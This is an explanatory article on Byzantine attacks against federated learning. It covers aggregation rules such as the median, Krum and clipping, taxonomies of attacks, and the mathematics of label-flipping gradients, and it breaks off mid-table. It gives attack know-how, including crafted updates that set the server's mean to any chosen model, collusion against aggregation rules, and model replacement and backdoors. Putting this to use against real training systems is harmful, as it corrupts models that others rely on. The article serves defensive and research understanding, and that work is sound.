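# Byzantine attacks on federated learning: label flipping and gradient ascent

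## Federated training and the idea of a Byzantine worker

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server holds the shared model, and participants, known as workers or clients, train it on their own data and send back only the resulting changes. A worker may be a phone or a whole organisation. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone users' photos and typed text in mind. According to Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

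The server can check only the vector of numbers that each worker returns, because it has no access to the worker's data or computation. A worker is Byzantine if it may depart from the protocol in any way, through a fault or on purpose, and honest otherwise. Two widely studied kinds of Byzantine behaviour are label flipping, in which a worker trains on data with wrong labels, and gradient ascent, in which it trains the model to do worse.

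### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, called its parameters and written w. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a vector of d slopes that points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent improves the model by taking small steps in the opposite direction.

Federated training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a template for these rounds. The server first selects some of the eligible workers. A phone, for example, might be eligible only while it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi. The server sends the selected workers the current parameters wₜ and a training program. Each worker runs the program on its own data and returns an update. The server combines the updates, changes the model and starts the next round.

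In the simplest version the update is a single gradient. Worker i computes gᵢ, the gradient at wₜ of the average loss on its own data, and with n workers the server takes the step

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where η is the step size. Suppose f of the n workers are Byzantine, a fraction δ = f/n. The server would then like to follow the honest mean gradient g, the average of gᵢ over the n − f honest workers alone. Since it does not know which workers those are, it has to estimate g from all n vectors.

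McMahan and colleagues call the single-gradient version FedSGD. It needs many rounds, which is a problem because phones have slow and intermittent connections, while the computation is negligible by comparison. The result is the same if each worker takes the gradient step itself, arriving at wₜ − ηgᵢ, and the server averages the resulting models. Each worker can therefore take many steps before it reports, as in their alternative, Federated Averaging or FedAvg. A worker with 600 examples that makes five passes over them in batches of 50 takes 60 steps per round. In their experiments, FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

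McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting points and averaged their parameters, which produced a very poor model. When both networks started from the same point, the averaged model had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this effect by starting every worker in a round from the same wₜ.

Local training also changes what an update is. A gradient depends only on the model and the data, while the result of 60 local steps also depends on the local learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes. After the first step, each worker computes gradients on its own version of the model, so honest updates can differ more. The sign convention changes too, because a gradient points uphill and the server subtracts it, whereas the difference between a worker's final model and wₜ points downhill and the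 server adds it. Reversing the sign does the same kind of damage in either case.

FedAvg weights each worker's update by its share of the data. If worker i holds mᵢ of the m examples, its update gets the weight mᵢ/m, so every example counts equally, whichever worker holds it. This matters for security because a worker with 90% of the examples gets 90% of the weight in the mean, and a server that cannot see the data has to rely on the worker's own count. Much of the theory of Byzantine workers avoids this complication by giving all workers the same weight, but *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still states the goal of training as a weighted sum of the workers' losses.

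### Phones and organisations

Cross-device training runs on phones and similar hardware. Avent and colleagues estimate a typical population of one million to ten billion devices, from which the server selects 50 to 5,000 for each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each device will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of those selected are expected to drop out of the round. Cross-silo training typically joins 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which are nearly always available and can all take part in every round. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives a wider range for silos, up to hundreds, and notes that the server in cross-device training has only limited control over which devices it reaches.

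The Byzantine fraction δ means different things in the two settings. If one of ten hospitals is Byzantine, δ is 0.1 in every round. Among phones, δ in a given round can differ considerably from δ in the population. For example, if 0.1% of all devices are Byzantine and the server samples 50 at random, about 95% of rounds contain no Byzantine worker. A defence that relies on each worker's behaviour in earlier rounds can use that history with hospitals, but has almost none for phones that participate only once.

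### Heterogeneity

Honest workers do not send identical updates. Some of the difference is sampling noise, which would remain even if every worker drew its data from the same source. The rest comes from heterogeneity, the systematic differences between workers' data. Statisticians call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues warned that with non-IID data, the loss on one worker's data can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall loss.

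Avent and colleagues sort the differences between workers' data by which part of the distribution varies. The inputs may differ, as when people write the same words by hand with a different slant. The mix of labels may differ, since pictures of kangaroos come mostly from Australia. The same label may cover inputs that look different, such as parked cars with and without snow. The same input may carry different labels, since people disagree about the sentiment of a sentence or the natural next word. Some workers also hold far more data than others.

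Disagreement over labels makes bad updates especially hard for a server to detect, because an honest worker whose users label things unusually can send much the same update as a worker with corrupted labels. Most experiments do not include such disagreement. Avent and colleagues observed that studies usually create heterogeneity by splitting an existing dataset so that workers hold different mixes of labels, and that how real federated datasets differ was an open question.

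The spread of honest updates limits what any defence can achieve. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses ρ² for a bound on the expected squared distance between two honest updates, and δ for the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. It adapts a standard result from robust statistics to show that, in some cases, every way of combining the updates has an expected squared error of at least δρ². If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, this minimum is a tenth of ρ², and adding workers at the same δ does not reduce it.

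### Aggregation rules

An aggregation rule is the function the server uses to combine n updates into one. The usual choice is the mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that it was the only rule in practical use. A single Byzantine worker can move the mean to any value, and robust aggregation rules are designed to limit that influence.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each of the d coordinates separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate. The trimmed mean discards the same fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values, then averages the rest.

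*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proposed Krum, which works with whole vectors. The server scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then returns the update with the lowest score. The guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n. Multi-Krum selects several updates in this way and averages them. It usually performs better than Krum, but it was not proved robust until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026).

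Two further rules shrink updates without discarding any. In norm bounding, the server scales every update longer than a threshold τ down to length τ, then takes the mean. Centred clipping, from Karimireddy and colleagues, limits each update's distance from a reference point v, usually the previous round's aggregate. The server computes each difference xᵢ − v, where xᵢ is worker i's update, shortens it to length τ if it is longer, and adds the average of the results to v.

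A small example with d = 1 shows how the rules behave. Four honest workers send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, so their mean is 1.1. A fifth, Byzantine worker sends either −20 or 0.6, which is much less conspicuous. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end, norm bounding uses τ = 2, and centred clipping uses v = 1 and τ = 0.5.

| Rule | Fifth worker sends −20 | Fifth worker sends 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.12 | 1.00 |
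| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Norm bounding | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Centred clipping | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With −20 as the fifth value, the mean has the wrong sign and the server steps uphill. The median and the trimmed mean return the same results as they do for 0.6, because the size of the fifth value doesn't matter once it is the smallest. But none of the rules returns 1.1. The trimmed mean discards the honest 1.5 along with the false value, and the median and Krum both return the honest 1.0. Even when the fifth worker sends 0.6, every result is a little too low.

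Discarding honest updates can reduce accuracy even when no worker is Byzantine. Shejwalkar and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1,000 workers on heterogeneous data from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The mean, the trimmed mean and norm bounding all gave 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum, which keeps only one worker's update, gave 46.9%.

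Karimireddy and colleagues found a related failure when training on handwritten digits. They made each class half as common as the one before, shuffled the data among 16 workers, and had each worker compute its gradient from one image at a time. Most gradients in any round then came from the two most common classes. The median and Krum treated the rest as outliers, and accuracy stalled at about 75%, the share of those two classes in the data. The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not limited to this accuracy.

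### From generals to gradients

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals camped around an enemy city who must agree by messenger on whether to attack or retreat, while traitors among them "may do anything they wish". The practical problem was how to compute reliably with redundant processors when some of them might malfunction. Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that he chose a story because Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers puzzle had shown him how much attention a story attracts. He first made the generals Albanian because he thought no Albanian was likely to object, but Jack Goldberg persuaded him to find another name.

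In "The Byzantine Generals Problem", all loyal generals must adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make that plan a bad one. Most of the paper concerns agreement, which is hard because a traitor can tell different generals different things. With three generals, a lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from the other lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying. If messages are unsigned, the problem can be solved only when more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Lamport and colleagues judged it hard to formalise what makes a plan bad and did not try.

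Blanchard and colleagues applied the idea to distributed gradient descent in 2017. They assumed a reliable central server that alone combines the messages, so the machines no longer had to reach agreement, and gradient descent gave a natural way to define a bad plan. Their resilience condition requires the expected output of the aggregation rule to have a positive inner product with the true gradient g, of at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖² for some angle α below 90 degrees. It also bounds how widely the output may vary. The server then moves downhill on average. There was some earlier work on learning with Byzantine machines, and Yin and colleagues cite a 2014 scheme that combined the machines' estimates once, at the end, using a median.

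The limit on the number of traitors also changed. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine (f < n/2), because otherwise no general guarantee is possible. If half or more are Byzantine, they can behave exactly like an honest group with different data, and the server has no grounds for preferring the group that is actually honest.

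The term "Byzantine" covered accidents as well as attacks from the beginning. The conference version of the Krum paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, lists software bugs, network delays and biases in local datasets as causes of failure alongside deliberate attackers. Treating biased data as a cause of failure looks odd in federated learning, where every worker's data are biased in some way and an honest worker may be the only source of a rare class.

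A server cannot tell a fault from an attack by inspecting an update. A programming error that reverses a sign produces the same vector as an attacker who reverses it on purpose, and because a Byzantine worker may by definition send any vector, an attacker can send anything a fault could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise note that untargeted attacks, which aim only to lower overall accuracy, do not differ from system failures for purposes of detection. Many federated systems also protect privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, and Avent and colleagues warn that such protections make both faults and attacks harder to find.

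An attacker and a faulty device differ in how they arrive at the vector they send. Blanchard and colleagues allow their Byzantine workers to know the aggregation rule, see what the honest workers send and plan together, none of which a broken phone does. Lamport and colleagues made the same distinction when they considered forged signatures. Making a lucky guess improbable was enough against random malfunction, but they needed cryptography against what they called malicious intelligence. A proof that holds for arbitrary vectors covers both cases, but it describes the worst that a knowledgeable opponent could do, and a faulty device will usually do much less.

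## How Byzantine behaviours are classified

Researchers usually classify attacks on federated learning by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Shejwalkar and colleagues use these three dimensions and subdivide each. Other groups add more dimensions. For example, *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also classifies attacks by whether the attacker has to tailor them to one defence or can use them against almost any.

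### Goals

Unlike an untargeted attack, a targeted attack aims at particular errors or a particular final model. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the goal more finely, by three attributes:

- Security violation: an attack on availability makes the model fail on ordinary inputs, so that its users get poor service. An attack on integrity gets certain inputs past the model while the service otherwise runs normally.
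- Attack specificity: a discriminate attack causes errors on a particular set or class of inputs, and an indiscriminate attack causes them on all or most inputs.
- Error specificity: the attacker wants one specific wrong answer, or accepts any wrong answer (a generic error).

In these terms, an untargeted attack is an indiscriminate attack on availability with a generic error. Targeted attacks are discriminate but may violate either integrity or availability. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of users who mark spam as "non-spam" while a shared email filter is learning from them. If they do this to get their own spam through, they violate integrity. For other people whose inboxes fill with spam, the same errors are a loss of availability. Error specificity doesn't matter here, because a filter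 with two classes can give only one wrong answer for each email.

Shejwalkar and colleagues treat backdoors separately. A semantic backdoor reacts to a feature that some inputs already have, such as stripes in the background of a car picture, while an artificial backdoor reacts to a trigger that someone has to add, such as a small letter F. Shejwalkar and colleagues class the artificial kind as indiscriminate because the trigger works on any input. Both kinds are still targeted in the broader sense, because the model errs only where the attacker wants it to.

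Researchers disagree about whether anyone has a reason to launch an untargeted attack. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, call it "not very interesting", because the attacker gains nothing from a useless model and the server will detect the problem. The server could then block groups of workers in turn and check the effect on training. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that a company could benefit from making a rival's model slightly worse. In their example, an attack reduces a handwriting model's accuracy from 85% to 78–82%. The rival has no benchmark, so it may assume that 82% is the best possible result.

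### Means, knowledge, timing and collusion

A worker can depart from the protocol at four points when producing its update: the labels of its data, the inputs, the local optimisation and the vector it sends. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, distinguish attacks on the training data from attacks on the parameters. They also describe an attack at a fifth point, the reported number of examples, which a worker overstates to gain more weight in FedAvg.

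Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly divide attacks by the access an attacker needs. Data poisoning requires access only to the data on a device, while model poisoning requires control of the device's software. They count gradient ascent as model poisoning, although the worker's data are correct. Data poisoning also limits what a worker can send. For instance, the function max(x, y) has a slope of 0 or 1 in each of its inputs, so no choice of data makes a worker compute a slope of 5, but an attacker who controls the update can send 5 anyway.

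Attackers differ in how much they know about the model, the aggregation rule and the other workers. A data poisoner may know nothing about the model, which Shejwalkar and colleagues call nobox knowledge. An attacker inside a device has whitebox knowledge, since it sees the current parameters whenever the server selects that device. Some attacks also require the honest workers' updates, and Xiang and colleagues call an attacker who has them omniscient. Baruch and colleagues showed that estimates of these updates can be enough if all workers' data come from the same distribution. The attacker computes honest updates on the workers it controls and uses their mean and standard deviation as estimates for all workers.

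In an offline attack, the attacker acts only once, before training starts. For example, they may flip the labels on a phone, which then sends a bad update whenever the server selects it. In an online attack, the attacker adapts the update to the current model in every round. Two kinds of access, two levels of knowledge about the model and two timings give eight combinations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two of them practical: offline data poisoning by an attacker who cannot see the model, and online model poisoning by one who can.

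Colluding attackers can defeat a rule that withstands any single attacker. Blanchard and colleagues consider a server that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose four honest workers send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. One Byzantine worker sends 100 and another sends 20.88, the average of all six values. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks 20.88. Krum prevents this by ignoring each update's most distant neighbours.

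A single attacker can control several colluding workers. In a Sybil attack, described by Raj P V and colleagues, one attacker creates many false identities. By contrast, *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each malicious worker acts alone.

The table combines these classifications for the basic versions of eight common behaviours. "Every round" means every round for which the server selects the worker.

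| Behaviour | What the worker does | Goal | Point of interference | Knowledge needed | Timing | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Trains as instructed on data with wrong labels | Either | Labels | Own data | Once, before training | Not needed |
| Gradient ascent | Trains to raise the loss on correct data | Untargeted | Local optimisation | Current model, own data | Every round | Optional |
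| Sign flipping | Sends the negative of the honest update | Untargeted | Update | Own honest update | Every round | Not needed |
| Random noise | Sends random numbers, or adds them to the honest update | Untargeted | Update, sometimes inputs | None, or own honest update | Every round | Not needed |
| Scaling | Multiplies an update to give it more influence | Either | Update | Own update | Any round | Not needed |
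| Inner-product manipulation | Sends a vector that turns the aggregate against the honest mean gradient | Untargeted | Update | Honest updates, or an estimate | Every round | Usual |
| Model replacement | Sends an update that cancels the others and installs the attacker's model | Targeted | Update | Current model, estimate of the other updates | One round can be enough | Not needed |
| Backdoor | Trains the model to give a chosen answer to inputs with a certain feature or trigger | Targeted | Inputs and labels, often also the update | Own data | Usually repeated | Optional |

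Some of these behaviours overlap. Sign flipping and gradient ascent give the same update if a worker takes a single gradient step, but can differ if it takes many. Model replacement normally includes scaling. Raj P V and colleagues explain that model replacement works best when training has nearly converged, because the honest workers' changes then roughly cancel out. The attacker can ignore those changes and send the difference between its own model and the current one, multiplied by the number of workers. Inner-product manipulation targets the positive inner product that Blanchard and colleagues require of a resilient aggregation rule.

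### One technique, several goals

An attacker's technique is often not enough to determine the goal. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, a worker that flips labels may replace every label y with 9 − y, so that 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. This attack is untargeted because it spreads errors over all the classes. If the worker relabels only the 1s as 7s, the attack is targeted.

Papers disagree on whether a full label flip is targeted. Kritharakis and colleagues call it targeted, although they define an untargeted attack as one that "broadly targets the entire system", which describes a full flip well. Xiang and colleagues class it as untargeted and add that the choice of wrong labels does not matter as long as the attack tries to reduce overall accuracy. Raj P V and colleagues call label flipping targeted when it swaps specific labels and untargeted when it shuffles them at random. It is unclear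 where the full flip belongs under this definition, since it swaps specific labels but does so in every class. The attributes of Shejwalkar and colleagues classify it more clearly, as an indiscriminate attack in which the attacker does not care which wrong answer the model gives.

Model poisoning can also serve either goal. Baruch and colleagues calculate how far a false value can lie from the mean in each coordinate without being detected. An attacker who wants to ruin the model moves every coordinate as far as this range allows. One who wants to plant a backdoor searches the same range for parameters that produce the chosen answer on the trigger and change other answers as little as possible.

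### What "preventing convergence" means

A training run converges, in the mathematical sense, if its parameters settle towards a limit. Researchers who study attacks often use the word more loosely. Baruch and colleagues count an attack as preventing convergence if it keeps the server from reaching good accuracy, and Xiang and colleagues use "convergence prevention" as a synonym for an untargeted attack. In this looser sense, preventing convergence can mean making a run diverge, stall, slow down or converge to a worse model.

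When a run diverges, the loss keeps rising or the parameters grow without limit. Researchers can detect this from the loss, the length of the parameter vector, or a drop in accuracy to the level of guessing, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. When a run stalls or slows down, the model stops improving or improves more slowly. Researchers can measure this by comparing the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy with and without Byzantine workers.

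A run that settles at a worse model does converge in the mathematical sense. Label flipping can have this effect under the mean, because the server then minimises a loss that mixes correct and false labels. To measure the damage, researchers compare the final accuracy or the honest workers' loss with what training could have achieved. Kritharakis and colleagues use two theoretical measures. If the loss f is convex, or bowl-shaped, they bound the expected gap between f(wₜ) and the lowest possible loss f*. Otherwise, as with neural networks, they bound the average squared length of the gradient over the run,

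(1/t) · Σ E‖∇f(wₛ)‖², with s running from 0 to t − 1.

Peng and colleagues compare aggregation rules by their "learning error", which measures what remains of the error after long training.

However, a small gradient does not guarantee a good model, because the gradient of a non-convex loss can also vanish at a poor one. Baruch and colleagues note that Krum had a proof of convergence, but that one of its inventors later objected that the parameters might converge to an ineffective model.

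Final accuracy alone cannot distinguish the three outcomes either. A model with 50% accuracy after 100 rounds may have stalled, may have settled permanently, or may be falling from 80%. Reported accuracy also depends on which model is chosen as final. In the procedure that Baruch and colleagues describe, the server tests the model after every round and keeps the best one, so a run that diverges late loses little reported accuracy.

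Steering the model to a state chosen beforehand is normally harder than preventing convergence, since most bad models will not do. Under the mean, however, a single worker can achieve any of these outcomes. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed, non-zero weights. If the last worker knows the other updates g₁, …, gₙ₋₁, it can pick any vector U and send

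gₙ = nU − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ₋₁)

The mean is then exactly U, and the choice of U determines what happens to the model:

- U = 0 leaves the model where it is, and a tenth of the honest mean gradient makes each step ten times shorter.
- The negative of the honest mean gradient, repeated every round, drives the loss up.
- The gradient of some other loss leads the model towards a minimum of that loss.
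- U = (wₜ − w*)/η makes the next model equal to w*, which can be any model the attacker has prepared.

The four honest updates in the collusion example add up to 4.4. If the model has one parameter at w = 3 and the step size is 0.1, a fifth worker can keep the parameter at 3 by sending −4.4, or move it to 7 by sending −204.4.

Researchers measure the success of untargeted and targeted attacks differently. For an untargeted attack, they report the loss of accuracy over all test inputs. For a backdoor, they report how often the model gives the attacker's answer on inputs with the trigger, along with its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker usually wants ordinary accuracy to stay high, because nobody is likely to deploy a model that fails its ordinary tests. If the goal is an exact set of parameters w*, success is measured by the distance between the model's parameters w and w*. Chen, Zhao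 and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, warn against judging an attack only by its success in the final round. They also measure how stable the success is over time and how much the attack lowers ordinary accuracy.

### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, including federated learning (NIST AI 100-2). For predictive models such as image classifiers, the main categories are availability, integrity and privacy attacks, with a further category for supply chain attacks. Privacy attacks aim to extract information about the training data or the model.

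Model poisoning appears under three of these headings: availability (NISTAML.011), integrity (NISTAML.026) and supply chains (NISTAML.051). The general entry for data poisoning (NISTAML.013) is under availability, while targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) and backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) are under integrity. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the first page of the index by Vassilev and colleagues, and it plans to correct the error in a later revision.

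Vassilev and colleagues discuss label flipping as both an availability attack and a targeted attack. An attacker may have to corrupt a large percentage of the training data to cause general damage, but several examples with the chosen wrong label can be enough to cause a targeted error. They make a similar distinction for model poisoning in federated learning, where availability attacks usually require control of a large percentage of workers, while targeted attacks can work through model replacement. Most backdoors fade if the attacker's workers do not take part regularly.

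This scheme differs from that of Shejwalkar and colleagues in three ways. NIST always places targeted poisoning under integrity, whereas they allow for either violation. NIST's six attacker capabilities include control over training data and over source code, but not collusion. The taxonomy also excludes faults without an attacker, so it has no class for a phone with damaged memory that sends random numbers.

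### Uses of the word "Byzantine"

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has no attack class called Byzantine, although it uses the word for defences, as in "Byzantine-resilient aggregation rules". The word's meaning varies elsewhere. Theorists such as Blanchard and colleagues use it in the broadest sense, which covers flipped labels, backdoors and broken hardware. The survey by Shi and colleagues also counts attacks through the training data as Byzantine, including backdoor triggers.

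Several applied papers use "Byzantine" more narrowly. Chen and colleagues divide poisoning into Byzantine attacks, which degrade the whole model, and backdoor attacks, which plant particular errors. A defence that withstands Byzantine attacks in this sense may do nothing against backdoors. Kritharakis and colleagues at one point restrict the word to untargeted model poisoning, such as sign flipping and noise, and leave out label flipping. But in their abstract they use it for adversarial attacks in general, and their formal definition allows a Byzantine worker to send any value.

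*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) lists Byzantine attacks, poisoning and Sybil attacks side by side, although a single attack can be all three. Shejwalkar and colleagues use "Byzantine failures" for accidents and "untargeted attacks" for deliberate damage.

Peng and colleagues contrast label poisoning with what they call the classical Byzantine model, in which workers may send any vector, however far it is from the honest mean gradient. In label poisoning, workers follow the protocol exactly on data with false labels. Peng and colleagues assume that each poisoned worker's gradient stays within some fixed distance A of the honest mean gradient for every w, and they prove this for softmax regression, a simple kind of classifier.

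Under the broad definition, a worker with flipped labels is still Byzantine, so a guarantee against arbitrary updates also covers label flipping, but the converse does not hold. This is why Peng and colleagues can prove that the mean sometimes does better than robust aggregation rules under label poisoning, even though Blanchard and colleagues proved that one arbitrary worker can control the mean completely.

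## What flipped labels do to a worker's update

A worker that flips labels runs the server's training program unchanged on partly mislabeled data, which limits the updates it can send. For a simple classifier, a few lines of algebra give both this limit and the final model.

### Ways of flipping labels

An attacker must choose a wrong label for each example. With C classes numbered 0 to C − 1, one common choice is to change label y to C − 1 − y. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule on three ten-class image datasets. If C is odd, the rule leaves the middle class unchanged. Shejwalkar and colleagues give C − y as the rule for odd C, but this turns class 0 into class C, which does not exist. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) instead uses a cyclic shift, which raises each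 label by one and changes the last class to class 0.

Random relabelling has no fixed map from old labels to new ones. In the version in *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation* (2025), the worker picks a random subset of its examples and gives each a random label.

Shejwalkar and colleagues call the fixed map static label flipping and compare it with a dynamic kind, in which each input gets the label that a model rates least probable. Their attacker cannot see the shared model, so it trains a substitute on the data it has. The attack was weaker when the substitute had a different architecture from the real model. Peng and colleagues let the worker consult the current shared model, so the false labels can change from round to round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that whether static or dynamic flipping was stronger depended on the dataset.

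### The gradient with a wrong label

Softmax regression has one parameter vector wₖ for each class k. For an input x, it computes the scores wₖ · x and turns them into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(wₖ · x) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · x)

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p_y, where y is the label. The loss is near zero if the model gives the label a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Its gradient with respect to wₖ is

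- (pₖ − [k = y]) x with the true label y
- (pₖ − [k = y′]) x with a flipped label y′

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The probabilities are the same in both lines, because they depend only on the input and the model. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves +x for the true class, −x for the false class and zero for every other class. The two gradients therefore always differ by a vector of length √2 ‖x‖, whatever the model's parameters are. If a worker flips a share b of its labels, its average gradient moves by at most √2 · b times the length of its longest input.

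Peng and colleagues prove a similar limit on the gradient itself, whose norm for one example is at most 2‖x‖ under any label. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) note that an attacker who only flips labels can produce only some of the gradients available to one who can also change the inputs, and that those gradients are only some of all possible vectors. With C classes, a label flipper can choose from only C gradients for each example.

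The limit no longer applies if the attacker also alters the computed update. *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience* notes that attackers often combine flipped labels with model replacement, which scales the update up. The attack is then model poisoning, and the false labels determine only the update's direction.

The gradient with the true label shrinks as the model learns, although the difference between the two gradients stays the same. Suppose a model with three classes gives an input the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the first class is correct. With the true label, the gradient's components for the three classes are −0.10x, 0.08x and 0.02x, and its length is 0.13‖x‖. If a worker relabels the input as the third class, the components are 0.90x, 0.08x and −0.98x, and the length is 1.33‖x‖, about ten times as much. As the true label's probability approaches 1, the length of the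 true-label gradient approaches zero and that of the flipped-label gradient approaches √2 ‖x‖.

The same algebra shows why dynamic flipping appeals to attackers. The squared length of the gradient under label k is (1 − 2pₖ + Σⱼ pⱼ²)‖x‖², which is largest when pₖ is smallest. So the least probable label gives both the highest loss and the longest gradient for that input.

In a neural network, these formulas hold for the last layer if x is the previous layer's output. That output changes during training and has no fixed limit, so the bound does not automatically apply. Peng and colleagues measured the distance between the poisoned worker's gradient and the honest mean gradient while training a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The distance stayed bounded throughout training under both static and dynamic flipping.

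### Where the mean settles

The two-class case shows how the honest and false gradients balance. For one input, let the margin m be the score of the true class minus the score of the false class. The model is right if m is positive, and it gives the true label the probability σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

An honest worker's loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which has the slope −σ(−m). Gradient descent on this loss raises the margin with a force of σ(−m). A worker with the flipped label has the loss ln(1 + eᵐ) and lowers the margin with a force of σ(m). If a fraction δ of the workers flip and the server takes the mean, the margin stops changing when

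(1 − δ) · σ(−m) = δ · σ(m)

Since σ(m)/σ(−m) = eᵐ, the solution is

m = ln((1 − δ)/δ)

For δ = 0.1, the margin is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the probability of the true label is 0.9. The model still gives the right answer, but with less confidence than it would have without flipped labels. The table shows the forces as the margin approaches this value, and its last column gives their weighted total for δ = 0.1.

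| Margin m | Probability of true label | Honest force upwards | Flipper's force downwards | Net force, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.17 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.08 |

At the start of training, honest workers and flippers send updates of the same length in opposite directions. *AntiFLipper* (2025) likewise notes that label flipping can produce updates of ordinary size, which centred clipping does not shorten. At the balance point, however, a flipper's gradient is nine times as long as an honest one, so limiting length helps. If the input has length 1 in suitable units and the server caps the length of every gradient at 0.3, each flipper's gradient shrinks from 0.9 to 0.3, and the probability of the true label rises from 0.90 to about 0.97.

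When a fraction δ of workers flip their labels, the trained model assigns the true label probability 1 − δ. With 1% of workers flipping, the margin is 4.6. With 40% flipping, it falls to 0.4, but the model still predicts the true label. At 50% the model cannot separate the classes, and above 50% it predicts the false label.

This result comes from a derivation, not an experiment, and depends on several assumptions. All workers hold equal amounts of similar data. Each sends a single gradient, and the server takes the plain mean. The attackers flip all their labels and never change them back. The model is flexible enough to set the margin for each kind of input separately, and training continues until the honest and flipped gradients balance.

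Under the same assumptions, the calculation also works for more classes and other kinds of flipping, because average cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the mix of labels. Under the fixed map, all the false labels for a class are the same wrong class, so the model assigns that class probability δ. Random relabelling spreads the false labels across classes. If δ is 0.6 and flippers draw uniformly from ten classes, including the correct one, the model assigns 0.46 to the true label and 0.06 to each wrong one. It still predicts correctly although most workers are flipping, whereas the fixed map would make it wrong everywhere at the same δ.

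Over many examples, the randomness in updates from random labels averages out, leaving a steady pull towards giving every class the same probability. *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience* describes these updates as virtually random, which may be fair for a small batch.

### Uneven data

When workers hold different data, the margin for a kind of input depends on the share of flipped labels among examples of that kind, not on the overall fraction δ. Suppose 30 workers train an image classifier, but only three of them have pictures of kangaroos, in equal numbers. If two of the three label their kangaroos as dogs, δ is below 7%, yet two-thirds of the kangaroo labels are false. The margin is then ln(1/2), or about −0.7, and the model calls a kangaroo a dog with probability 0.67. The other 27 workers cannot correct this error because they have no pictures of kangaroos.

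Peng and colleagues varied heterogeneity and the share of flipped labels in an experiment with ten workers, one of them poisoned. They trained a two-layer network on MNIST and flipped each of the poisoned worker's labels from y to 9 − y with a given probability. A lower value of the parameter β meant that they spread each class less evenly over the workers. The table gives the test accuracy they reached with the mean.

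| Probability of flipping | Fairly even data (β = 5) | Uneven data (β = 0.1) | Very uneven data (β = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
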